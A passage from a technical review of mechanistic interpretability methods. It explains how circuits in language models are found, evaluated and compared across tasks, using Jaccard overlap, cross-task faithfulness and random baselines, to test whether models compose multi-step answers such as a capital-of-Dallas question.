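Here n is a component and ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides the output among the components of each layer in turn while trying to preserve the total. The researcher runs a backward pass while holding the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each activation function constant, so that the model's layers behave as if they were linear. This takes as much computation as EAP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in *RelP*. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by patching was 0.006 for the gradient method and 0.956 for RelP.

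Holding the attention weights constant is a drawback for research on composition, because it misses any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The previous-token head in the induction circuit works this way, since its output enters the later head's keys.

### Learning a mask

A mask turns the search into an optimisation problem. Each component or edge i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of its clean and corrupted activations:

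mᵢ zᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) zᵢ′

An optimiser then adjusts these numbers, but not the weights of the model, to minimise a loss. In simplified form, with Hₘ for the masked model, this is

loss(m) = D(G ‖ Hₘ) + λ Σ mᵢ

The divergence measures how much the masked model differs from the full one. The sum penalises circuit size, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. Unlike ACDC, this method evaluates all parts together, but it needs a training run for each task and each value of λ.

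A flexible search may also assemble a circuit that the model does not use. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a model's weights so that it lost the behaviour, then ran the same methods on it. Mask learning could still partly reproduce the original outputs, especially with zero ablation. Researchers continue to develop such methods. One, used as a baseline in *S^3martCirc* (2026), searches for a compact circuit by optimising an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the circuit retains.

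### Four properties of a good circuit

After scoring the edges, the researcher adds them to the circuit in order of importance, usually by absolute value so that negative heads stay in, and drops any component left without an input or an output. The circuit should then pass several checks on prompts not used in the search. Below, C is the circuit, and G∖C is the model with the circuit ablated.

| Property | Question | Formula |
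|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit do what the model does? | (m − b′) / (b − b′) |
| Completeness | Does the circuit contain every important part? | D(G∖C ‖ G) should be large |
| Minimality | Does every edge e matter? | δ(e) = average of \|score(C) − score(C∖e)\| |
| Necessity | Does ablating the circuit do more harm than ablating a random set? | [acc(random set ablated) − acc(circuit ablated)] / acc(nothing ablated) |

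Faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the full model's result on clean inputs, b′ is its result on corrupted inputs, and m is the circuit's result when everything outside it is corrupted. If the results are logit differences of b = 4, b′ = −4 and m = 3, faithfulness is 7/8, or about 88%. Other researchers divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 75% for the same circuit.

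The completeness formula is a shortcut. "Interpretability in the Wild", which described the IOI circuit, uses a stricter definition: for any set K of parts in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing it from the model should leave two networks that behave alike. A circuit of 20 components has more than a million such sets, too many to test. The paper's definition of minimality also lets researchers remove other parts first, because a component may matter only when its substitute is gone.

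The necessity formula comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). They draw the random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, because removing that much of any network does some damage. If accuracy is normally 90% but falls to 80% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 20)/90 = 0.67.

### Tests against chance

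A faithfulness of 80% means little unless we know how well a random subgraph would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned such criteria into five statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on each example, either the circuit or the full model scores higher. If they are equivalent, each should win about half the time. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside 40–60%.
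- Independence: the researcher ablates the circuit and compares what remains with the full model. If the remainder still tends to do better on the examples where the full model does better, information relevant to the task has survived outside the circuit.
- Minimality: the researcher adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of its edges and records the change, and repeats this at least a thousand times. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing these random ones.

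The other two tests are easier to pass. For sufficiency, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. To show this at a 5% significance level with the 100 random circuits that Shi and colleagues drew, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. For partial necessity, ablating the circuit must do more damage than ablating random circuits usually does.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from models compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known, and both had the properties of an ideal circuit. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three ideal tests. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the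 IOI circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely when there are few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

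### The ablation is part of the result

In the same study, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the circuit for IOI or Greater-Than did more damage than ablating the entire model. This result makes no sense as a fact about the model, and it occurred when they ablated with corrupted activations but not with zeros.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices involved in measuring a circuit's faithfulness: the units of the graph, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy information in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Of the seven earlier studies they reviewed, no two made the same six choices. In their own experiments, apparently minor changes could greatly alter a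 circuit's measured faithfulness. The IOI circuit, for example, was specified in terms of edges but evaluated by ablating nodes, which leaves connections open that the circuit is not supposed to need.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the Dallas example, suppose everything outside the circuit takes its values from the Oakland prompt. Those values still carry the information that the question is about a capital, so the circuit only has to supply what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. With zero ablation, the rest of the model supplies nothing, so the circuit must also compute that the question is about a capital. The faithfulness scores from the two experiments therefore measure different abilities.

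The search is as sensitive to its settings as the evaluation is. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges in hand-made circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence as the metric and corrupted activations. Changing the metric to logit difference lowered the score to 0.59, and keeping KL divergence but using zeros in place of corrupted activations lowered it to 0.54. The hand-made circuits may contain errors, but those errors would not explain why changing one setting makes the same algorithm agree with them so much less.

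### Backup heads and OR gates

Some attention heads do little until another head is ablated, then take over its work. Suppose a main head adds 3 points to the correct logit and a backup head adds nothing. When a researcher ablates the main head, the backup adds 2.5 points, so the logit falls by only 0.5. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing. A researcher who ablates one head at a time will therefore underestimate the main head and overlook the backup. Ablating both lowers the logit by the full 3 points.

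*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem in terms of logic gates. Suppose components A and B both feed a later component. That component can act as an AND gate, which needs both inputs, an OR gate, which needs at least one, or an ADDER, which sums them.

| A | B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
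| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary discovery, which Chen and colleagues call noising, starts from the clean run in the top row and switches off one input at a time. The outputs of the AND gate and the ADDER change, but the output of the OR gate stays at 1, so neither of its inputs seems to matter. Denoising starts from the corrupted run in the bottom row and restores one input at a time. It reveals both inputs of the OR gate and of the ADDER, but misses those of the AND gate. Running both searches distinguishes the three types, because AND edges appear only under noising, OR edges only under denoising, and ADDER edges under both. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or an ADDER edge may pass one and not the other. When Chen and colleagues applied this method to language models, the OR gates typically connected backup paths for the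 same function.

The methods fail on OR gates in different ways. ACDC removes one input without loss, after which the other becomes indispensable and stays. In a toy model that Conmy and colleagues built, both ACDC and mask learning recovered one of the two inputs, and a gradient method recovered neither. The gate in that model was

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With both inputs at 1, the output is flat, just like the levelled-off curve that defeats EAP. EAP-IG does better here. If both inputs rise evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 at the first two of five steps and 0 at the rest, so each input gets a score of 0.4.

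OR gates can mislead a researcher who compares tasks. A model might find a city's state along two redundant paths, and use both when it answers f and when it answers the composite question. If a search keeps one path for f and the other for the composite task, the comparison will show no overlap in a step that the tasks share. Ablation can also mislead, because if the researcher removes only the path found for f, the other path keeps both tasks working. Continued success on the composite task is evidence of a direct mechanism only if the ablation has broken f.

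### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Redundancy also means that several circuits may fit the data equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Chen and colleagues show that a minimal faithful circuit needs all the inputs of every AND gate and ADDER but only one input of each OR gate. A model with ten independent two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits, all equally faithful. Hanna and colleagues expect far fewer alternatives if the circuit must be complete as well as faithful, but they did not find a practical way to prove completeness.

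Faithfulness, the usual criterion for judging circuits, can favour the worse of two. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports an experiment with four discovery methods on 14 tasks, with 30 random seeds for each combination. Among circuits of equal size from the same method, faithfulness sometimes ranked one above another that performed better on held-out examples. Repeating a search with different prompts and seeds shows which edges recur, but an edge can also recur because the method makes the same mistake every time.

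### The choice of units

The five models that Li and Subramani compared have between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. Two tasks can share an MLP block without sharing any neurons in it, so the choice between components and neurons affects any later comparison of circuits.

Small units may also vary from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, taking the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The task's circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the units in a single prompt's circuit when the units were components, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Low overlap between the neurons of two tasks is therefore hard to interpret, because two prompts from the same task may also share few neurons.

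Token positions can matter too. In the circuit for Python documentation, one attention head does different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues could not see this in ACDC's output because they treated the head as a single node across all positions. Two tasks could share such a head but need it for different jobs. Edges give more detail than nodes because they show where a component sends its output, which may differ between tasks, and claims about composition are about what passes from one part to another.

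### One procedure for every task

No method is best on all of these counts, though benchmarks now make comparison easier. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, plots faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. It then measures the area under the curve, called the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the distance between circuit and model across sizes, called the circuit-model distance (CMD). CMD is the better guide for someone who wants to describe the model, because it counts a circuit that outperforms the model as an error, while CPR rewards it. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which uses both measures, calls the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs one of the leading gradient-based methods. That makes it a reasonable first choice, with direct patching of the highest-scoring edges as a check. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers 13 discovery algorithms and matched baselines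 in one software library, which makes it practical to repeat a comparison with a second method.

The researcher should use the same method for f, g, the composite task and the controls, with the same units, metric and ablation. The threshold can set either the size of the circuits or their faithfulness. If the circuits are the same size, the one for a harder task may leave out much of what the task needs, whereas equally faithful circuits can differ widely in size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) sets faithfulness, searching for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues required 85%, and their circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, was much larger than the others. A large circuit will contain more of any other circuit by chance, so the researcher should choose one rule in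 advance and check whether the conclusion also holds under the other.

Mixing methods would be worse than mixing thresholds. In Li and Subramani's experiments, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had less in common than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

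## Whether the tasks share components, and what sharing proves

After using the same procedure to find circuits for f, g, the composite task and the controls, a researcher can compare them. If the model answers the Dallas question by composition, the circuit for that question should contain much of the circuit for naming a city's state. But a count of shared components means little until we know how many components two unrelated tasks share. Unrelated tasks can share more than half when the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

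### Measures of overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For circuits A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components. If the composite circuit has 20 components, the circuit for f has 15, and 10 belong to both, the two circuits have 25 distinct components in total and the index is 10/25 = 0.4.

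The index penalises differences in size. Suppose the composite circuit had 60 components and included all 15 of f's. The index would drop to 15/60 = 0.25, although this result fits composition better than the previous one. Intersection over minimum avoids the problem by dividing by the size of the smaller circuit:

IoM(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

This gives 10/15 = 0.67 in the first case and 1 in the second, where the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. This number is more relevant because composition predicts containment, but large circuits score higher on it by chance. A circuit with half of the model's components would contain about half of any random circuit.

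Both measures count components without weighting them by importance. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. It is the usual faithfulness score, measured on prompts from task A while every edge outside task B's circuit is set to its corrupted value. Only the list of edges comes from task B, and all activations come from task A prompts. The score can be high in one direction and low in the other.

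For the Dallas questions, a low cross-task faithfulness score would be hard to interpret. The circuit for f can't look up capitals, so it should fail on the composite question even in a model that composes. The composite circuit would have to work out Texas but not output it, so it might fail when the question asks for the state. Cross-task faithfulness is better for testing whether two tasks use the same mechanism than whether one mechanism is part of another.

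### How much overlap to expect by chance

If a model has N components, and we draw one circuit of n components and another of K at random, they will share nK/N on average. Two random circuits of 100 components out of 1,000 share about 10. Together they have 190 different components, so their Jaccard index is 10/190, or about 0.05. The probability that they share exactly k is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

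where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hanna and colleagues use this formula, the hypergeometric distribution, to test whether an overlap is larger than chance. In the example, even 20 shared components would be significant at the 1% level.

Real circuits are not random draws, though. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 components are in every circuit, and that each circuit draws its other 40 at random from the remaining 940. The circuits for two unrelated tasks then share the 60 plus about 40 × 40/940 = 1.7 more, so their Jaccard index is 61.7/138.3, or about 0.45. This overlap would be extremely significant under the test, but any two tasks would overlap about as much, so it isn't evidence of a particular connection between these two.

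The common core can also hide a real relation. If the circuits of f and the composite task share 70 components instead of 62, the index rises only from 0.45 to 0.54, which looks like a small difference. Any claim about f and the composite task rests on the overlap that remains after the researcher removes the 60 components that appear in every circuit. The two circuits then share 10 of their remaining 40 components, where chance would give fewer than two.

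Actual models have such a floor. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, and every pair had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for components. For edges, the index was often between 0.05 and 0.15, but it reached about 0.4 for closely related tasks, such as naming the country for a capital and the capital for a country. Edge overlap therefore separates related from unrelated tasks more clearly than component overlap does.

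A baseline also has to match the circuits' mix of component types. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The circuits that Li and Subramani found in it with EAP-IG typically had about 24 components, about 22 of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 24 components would share two or three, for an index of 0.05. But two random sets that each contained 22 of the MLP blocks and 2 of the heads would share 18 or 19, for an index of about 0.63. In the two Gemma models that Li and Subramani tested, the index for pairs of tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1, with identical circuits for evaluating true-or-false expressions and for IOI, the task of working out who receives the ring. So the lower values are about what we would expect from two circuits that both consist mostly of MLP blocks but are otherwise unrelated.

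### Equal overlap, unequal function

Hanna and colleagues also show that similar amounts of overlap can go with very different behaviour. The circuits for naming a thing's category and for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Two variants of the Greater-Than task, one with prices and one with number sequences, had an index of 0.64, and each circuit did the other's task well.

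Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Overlap predicted faithfulness poorly in the middle of the range, where most interesting comparisons lie. Replacing the Jaccard index with a containment measure captured the advantage of the large category circuit, but it also made that circuit look similar to the circuits for tasks it could not do.

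One reason is that a few connections matter far more than the rest. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block is often crucial, and a circuit without it can fail whatever else it contains. When Hanna and colleagues used plain edge attribution patching on IOI, the smallest circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. A circuit can thus share 90% of its components with another circuit for the same task and still lack the parts it needs to work.

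The large category circuit also did moderately well on subject–verb agreement and on choosing gendered pronouns, two tasks that have little to do with categories. So high cross-task faithfulness may mean only that a circuit is big enough to include the components needed for other tasks.

### Does a task suffer most from losing its own circuit?

Li and Subramani ran the most direct test of whether circuits are specific to their tasks. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, IOI, answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and applied each method at the level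 of whole components and of single MLP neurons. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks, using 200 fresh prompts per task.

Let drop(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit of task B. The specificity gap of task A is

gap(A) = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over the other tasks B

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed, and an average of 55 when the other five tasks' circuits are removed in turn, its gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means the task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do.

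Li and Subramani report these averages over models and tasks. Gaps are in percentage points of accuracy. Necessity is the damage beyond what ablating a matched random set causes, measured here with zero ablation.

| Units | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.49 |
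| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.50 |

The component-level circuits found with EAP-IG matter a good deal but are not at all task-specific. Ablating the IOI circuit hurts addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit does. The RelP average combines gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. Ablating RelP's component-level circuits also did little more damage than ablating random sets, so some gaps may be close to zero because the circuits are not important for any task.

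The size of the circuits could explain some of the missing specificity. Removing a circuit that includes 22 of a model's 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin any task, even one with a quite distinct mechanism, because so little of the model remains. The random control has a related problem in Gemma 2 2B, where only about four MLP blocks outside the circuit are available to sample. But the gap was also near zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits consist mostly of attention heads. When Li and Subramani varied the size of the circuits, the component-level results stayed close to zero for circuits that made up 5% of the model or more, apart from a few cases in the Gemma models. At 1%, the circuit for addition was specific in most models.

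### What is common and what is exclusive

To find out where the damage comes from, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into the components both tasks use, those only the first uses and those only the second uses, then ablated each set separately. For this test they kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt. Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more, and for IOI, colours and true-or-false expressions it had little effect even on their own task. Li and Subramani suspect that the exclusive components are either noise from the discovery method or components that contribute to the task but can't support it alone.

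Removing the components exclusive to addition, however, eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a component-level circuit can contain a part specific to its task, and the overall gap can hide it because removing the shared core does so much damage by itself.

Part of that core is visible in Llama 3.2 3B, where 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One of these heads directed most of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, which contains no information about the question. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. They did not analyse what the MLP blocks do, and the six tasks could use different neurons in them.

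### Finer units

The results for neurons fit that possibility. Neuron-level circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 for every pair except the two sets of science questions, which reached between 0.35 and 0.56. Ablating a task's own neurons hurts performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. But neuron-level circuits vary so much from prompt to prompt that a task's circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on a given question. The gap between these two ablation effects also shrinks as the circuits grow. When each prompt's circuit included 30% of the scored neurons instead of 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 for RelP.

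Keeping only the neurons that recur may leave out the ones a task depends on. In IOI, ablating the circuit built from recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right person change from one prompt to the next.

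Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. The specificity gap in Gemma 2 2B averaged 28.3% of normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were a little more consistent between prompts. They covered 17% of a single prompt's circuit on average, compared with 9% for neurons in the same model, though most of that difference came from addition. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller. These results come from one model with one set of autoencoders, so features may still be able to combine the stability of components with the specificity of neurons.

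The method used to find circuits, like granularity, affects how much overlap we measure. At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. Some of the overlap between tasks must therefore come from the method, such as EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks.

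None of the six tasks is a step in another. Li and Subramani also tested no multi-step tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters, so their results don't count against composition. The results do show how much overlap to expect between tasks when neither is a step in the other. The overlap between f and the composite task has to be well above that level to be evidence of composition.

### Sequences, sums and sentences

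Other researchers have taken shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared three tasks in GPT-2 Small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt names people born in February, March and April, then introduces another person and leaves that person's birth month blank. The corrupted prompts kept the surrounding words but replaced the sequence with items of the same type in random order.

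The three circuits shared four important attention heads and several MLP blocks. Removing any one of the heads lowered performance on all three tasks, by 28% to 79%. Removing the MLP block in the same layer as the last of these heads lowered it by more than 90%. Lan and colleagues infer a common procedure from where the heads attend. Early heads detect members of a sequence, a later head carries this information to the last position, another attends to the most recent member, and the MLP block computes the next one. They report a similar sub-circuit in Llama 2 7B.

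Li and Subramani object that such comparisons don't establish whether the shared components belong to a common algorithm or are simply necessary for every task. They make the same objection to Merullo and colleagues' finding that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads, and to work on overlapping circuits for editing strings. The corrupted prompts partly address this objection for the sequence tasks, because they exclude components that do nothing with the order. They would not exclude a head that carries any relevant token to the last position, or an MLP block that most tasks need to produce a sensible word. If removing an MLP block lowers performance by more than 90% on three sequence tasks, that block may be where the model finds the next member of a sequence, but we would need to know how much removing it lowers performance on other tasks.

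A study with more varied tasks can separate what a prompt contains from what the model must do with it. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included calculating an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3, calculating the same expression written in words, and converting the symbols into words without calculating anything. Other tasks were purely linguistic, such as subject–verb agreement. The study compared the circuits by their edges and by cross-task faithfulness.

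The two calculation circuits were relatively similar, although one task used digits and the other used words. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not especially similar, although the expression was the same. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits had little in common by either measure. Machinery that every task uses would make all pairs look alike, and vocabulary would group the tasks by how their prompts look, so neither easily explains this pattern.

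Circuit size still made a difference. With a fixed 2.5% of all edges, the spelling-out circuit in Llama 3.1 8B could do a fair share of the calculation task. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that was 85% faithful to its own task, the spelling-out circuit in Qwen3 8B transferred only weakly to calculation. They suggest the fixed size had included edges that spelling out doesn't need.

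Their experiment also includes a pair of tasks in which one is close to being a part of the other. To calculate 6 + 2 * 5, a person first has to see that 2 * 5 comes before the addition, and one of the tasks asked only for the term to calculate first. The circuit for this task could not fully do the calculation, as expected, but the calculation circuits could not fully do this task either. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't treat choosing the first term as a separate step and calculate in some other way, perhaps by handling several terms at once. But a model could also choose the first term internally without being able to report it through the same circuit, so the result is only a reason to doubt composition in this case.

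Low overlap is also ambiguous. Kisako and colleagues found pairs of tasks whose circuits shared few edges but still transferred to some extent. A few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, and an index that counts every edge equally would barely reflect them. The researchers used only EAP-IG, and their main results cover only the first token of each answer, which is a limitation when the answer is a whole phrase.

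### The reply that reuse is how models generalise

So far, shared components have appeared mainly as something to subtract before looking for what is specific to a task. Li and Subramani point out that this assumes the circuits of different tasks ought to be distinct. Training may instead favour operations that serve many purposes, such as finding an item in the text or linking a name to a property. A model that can reuse an operation in a new context is more likely to handle that context well. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake.

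The best evidence for the reply comes from arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The typical model solved 87% of the problems in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. To find the circuits, they swapped the plus and minus signs and scored each MLP neuron by its effect on the model's preference between its own answers to the two versions. They defined the circuit as the top 1% of neurons by this score. They used the model's answers, right or wrong, because a circuit for the correct answer would not describe what the model does on problems it usually fails.

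The Jaccard index with the circuit for digits averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. All three are well above chance. Two random sets that each contain 1% of the neurons would share 0.01% of them on average, giving an index of 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.005. The index for English is nearly thirty times that, and corresponds to sharing about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit.

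Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. On individual problems, the answer was almost always wrong when the digit circuit's neurons contributed little, and more often right, but far from always, when they contributed a lot. De Varda and colleagues also confirmed by direct patching that these neurons affect the answers as much as their scores suggest, at least closely enough to predict which problems the model solves.

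Failure could cause the low overlap instead of resulting from it. A model that can't interpret the Italian number words has to guess, and guessing will use different neurons from calculating. De Varda and colleagues report that circuits taken from problems the model can't solve don't predict success in other formats, which fits the idea that a working mechanism has to carry over for the model to succeed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the digit circuit's contribution helped predict success even after accounting for the model's uncertainty about its answer, though uncertainty alone was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. The researchers add that they know which neurons the formats share but not what those neurons compute.

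*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also measures how many of the top-ranked neurons for arithmetic are shared across symbols, program code and word problems as the circuits grow. If the three formats drew on a large pool of generic neurons, the overlap should rise steadily with circuit size. It did not, and the paper concludes that the highest-ranked neurons form a compact core while lower-ranked ones belong to particular formats. However, a small set of neurons that matter for every kind of prompt would produce the same result, so this result alone doesn't show that the core is specific to arithmetic.

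These results support the reply for one kind of generalisation, performing the same operation on the same numbers in different notation. A composite task also requires the model to apply an operation to a result it has just computed, and a neuron that is used for both digits and number words may never do that. Reuse is compatible with composition and would reduce the resources it needs, but a model could reuse its arithmetic neurons in every language and still answer the Dallas question from a stored association.

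### The controls an overlap claim needs

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, provide a good example of a matched baseline. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long rows of the symbols B and C and looked for attention heads through which the numbers of Bs and Cs affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then tested the same heads on a task in ordinary English, in which the model reads sixteen reports, some saying that an item is open and others that it is closed, and judges which state has more support. Ablating eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8. So the heads matter in both settings, and neither their number nor their depth explains the drop in accuracy. To claim that the heads are specific to weighing evidence,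 Li and colleagues would also need to measure the effect of the same ablation on tasks that involve no evidence.

For f and the composite task, a full set of controls would look like this:

| Control | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer | Overlap that follows from the size and make-up of the circuits |
| Unrelated tasks with the same prompt layout and answer format | Components that serve every task, or every answer of that kind |
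| Two circuits for the same task, each from half of the prompts | Noise in the search, which limits how high any overlap can be |
| A second discovery method | Overlap that comes from what one method tends to select |
| Edges or neurons as well as components | Tasks that pass through the same component but use it differently |
| Ablation of the shared components, with accuracy measured on all tasks | Shared components that are no more important to these two tasks than to others |

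Researchers usually pay too little attention to answer format when they compare tasks. Li and Subramani's RelP circuits for the colour question overlapped with those for the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86. The two kinds of question require quite different knowledge, but both are multiple choice and answered with a letter. A researcher who compared only these tasks could easily conclude that looking up a colour in a passage and answering a science question involve the same reasoning.

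Comparing the circuits from two halves of the same task's prompts shows the most overlap to expect in the other comparisons. If two halves of the prompts for f give neuron-level circuits with an index of 0.3, an index of 0.25 between f and the composite task is close to the maximum. The same 0.25 would be unremarkable for component-level circuits. For the Dallas questions, the most demanding control is the question about the city's football team. The composite circuit should share clearly more with the circuit for f than with the circuit for the football question. Ablating the components it shares with f's circuit but not with the football circuit should then hurt performance on f and the composite task, and leave performance on the football question mostly intact.

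## Whether a shared component does the same job in both tasks

Suppose one attention head belongs to the circuit for f, naming the state that contains a city, and to the circuit for the composite question about Dallas, but not to the circuit for the football question. If the model composes, the head might read from "Dallas" and write Texas into the residual stream in both tasks. But it might instead write Texas when the task is to name the state and Austin when the task is to name the capital. Ablating the head would harm both tasks in either case, so we can't distinguish the two cases by overlap or ablation.

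Some recent work still infers shared function from overlap between circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade texts, calls overlap between tasks "established evidence of shared computation". In Gemma 3 12B, any two of the paper's grading tasks share about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlap at least as much, so noise doesn't explain the result. But that comparison can't show whether the shared components do the same job in each task.

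In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the parts of two circuits with the most heads in common are not necessarily the most interchangeable. They gave CodeLlama-13B, an open model for program code, a list of boxes and their contents and asked what one box contains. An object can enter a box through the opening description ("the peach is in Box 1") or through a later instruction ("Put the watch into Box 1"). The circuits for these two cases shared the most heads at the end, among those that attend to the object and raise its logit. The early heads, which pass on the object's position, were mostly different. Yet when Tang and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time from one circuit to the other, the early heads were the most interchangeable.

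### Four checks

A researcher can compare a shared component's behaviour across the two tasks in four ways to find out what it does. The last column gives the predictions for a head that supplies Texas in both f and the composite task.

| Check | Measurement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What it attends to | Its attention weights | "Dallas", or a later position that already holds information about Dallas |
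| What it writes | Its output, multiplied by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it favours | Texas in both tasks, and not Austin |
| Which later components it affects | The response of each later component when the head's output changes | In f, components that output the state; in the composite task, components that look up a capital |
| Whether an intervention carries over | The composite answer for Dallas after inserting the head's output from an f prompt about Oakland | A shift from Austin towards Sacramento |

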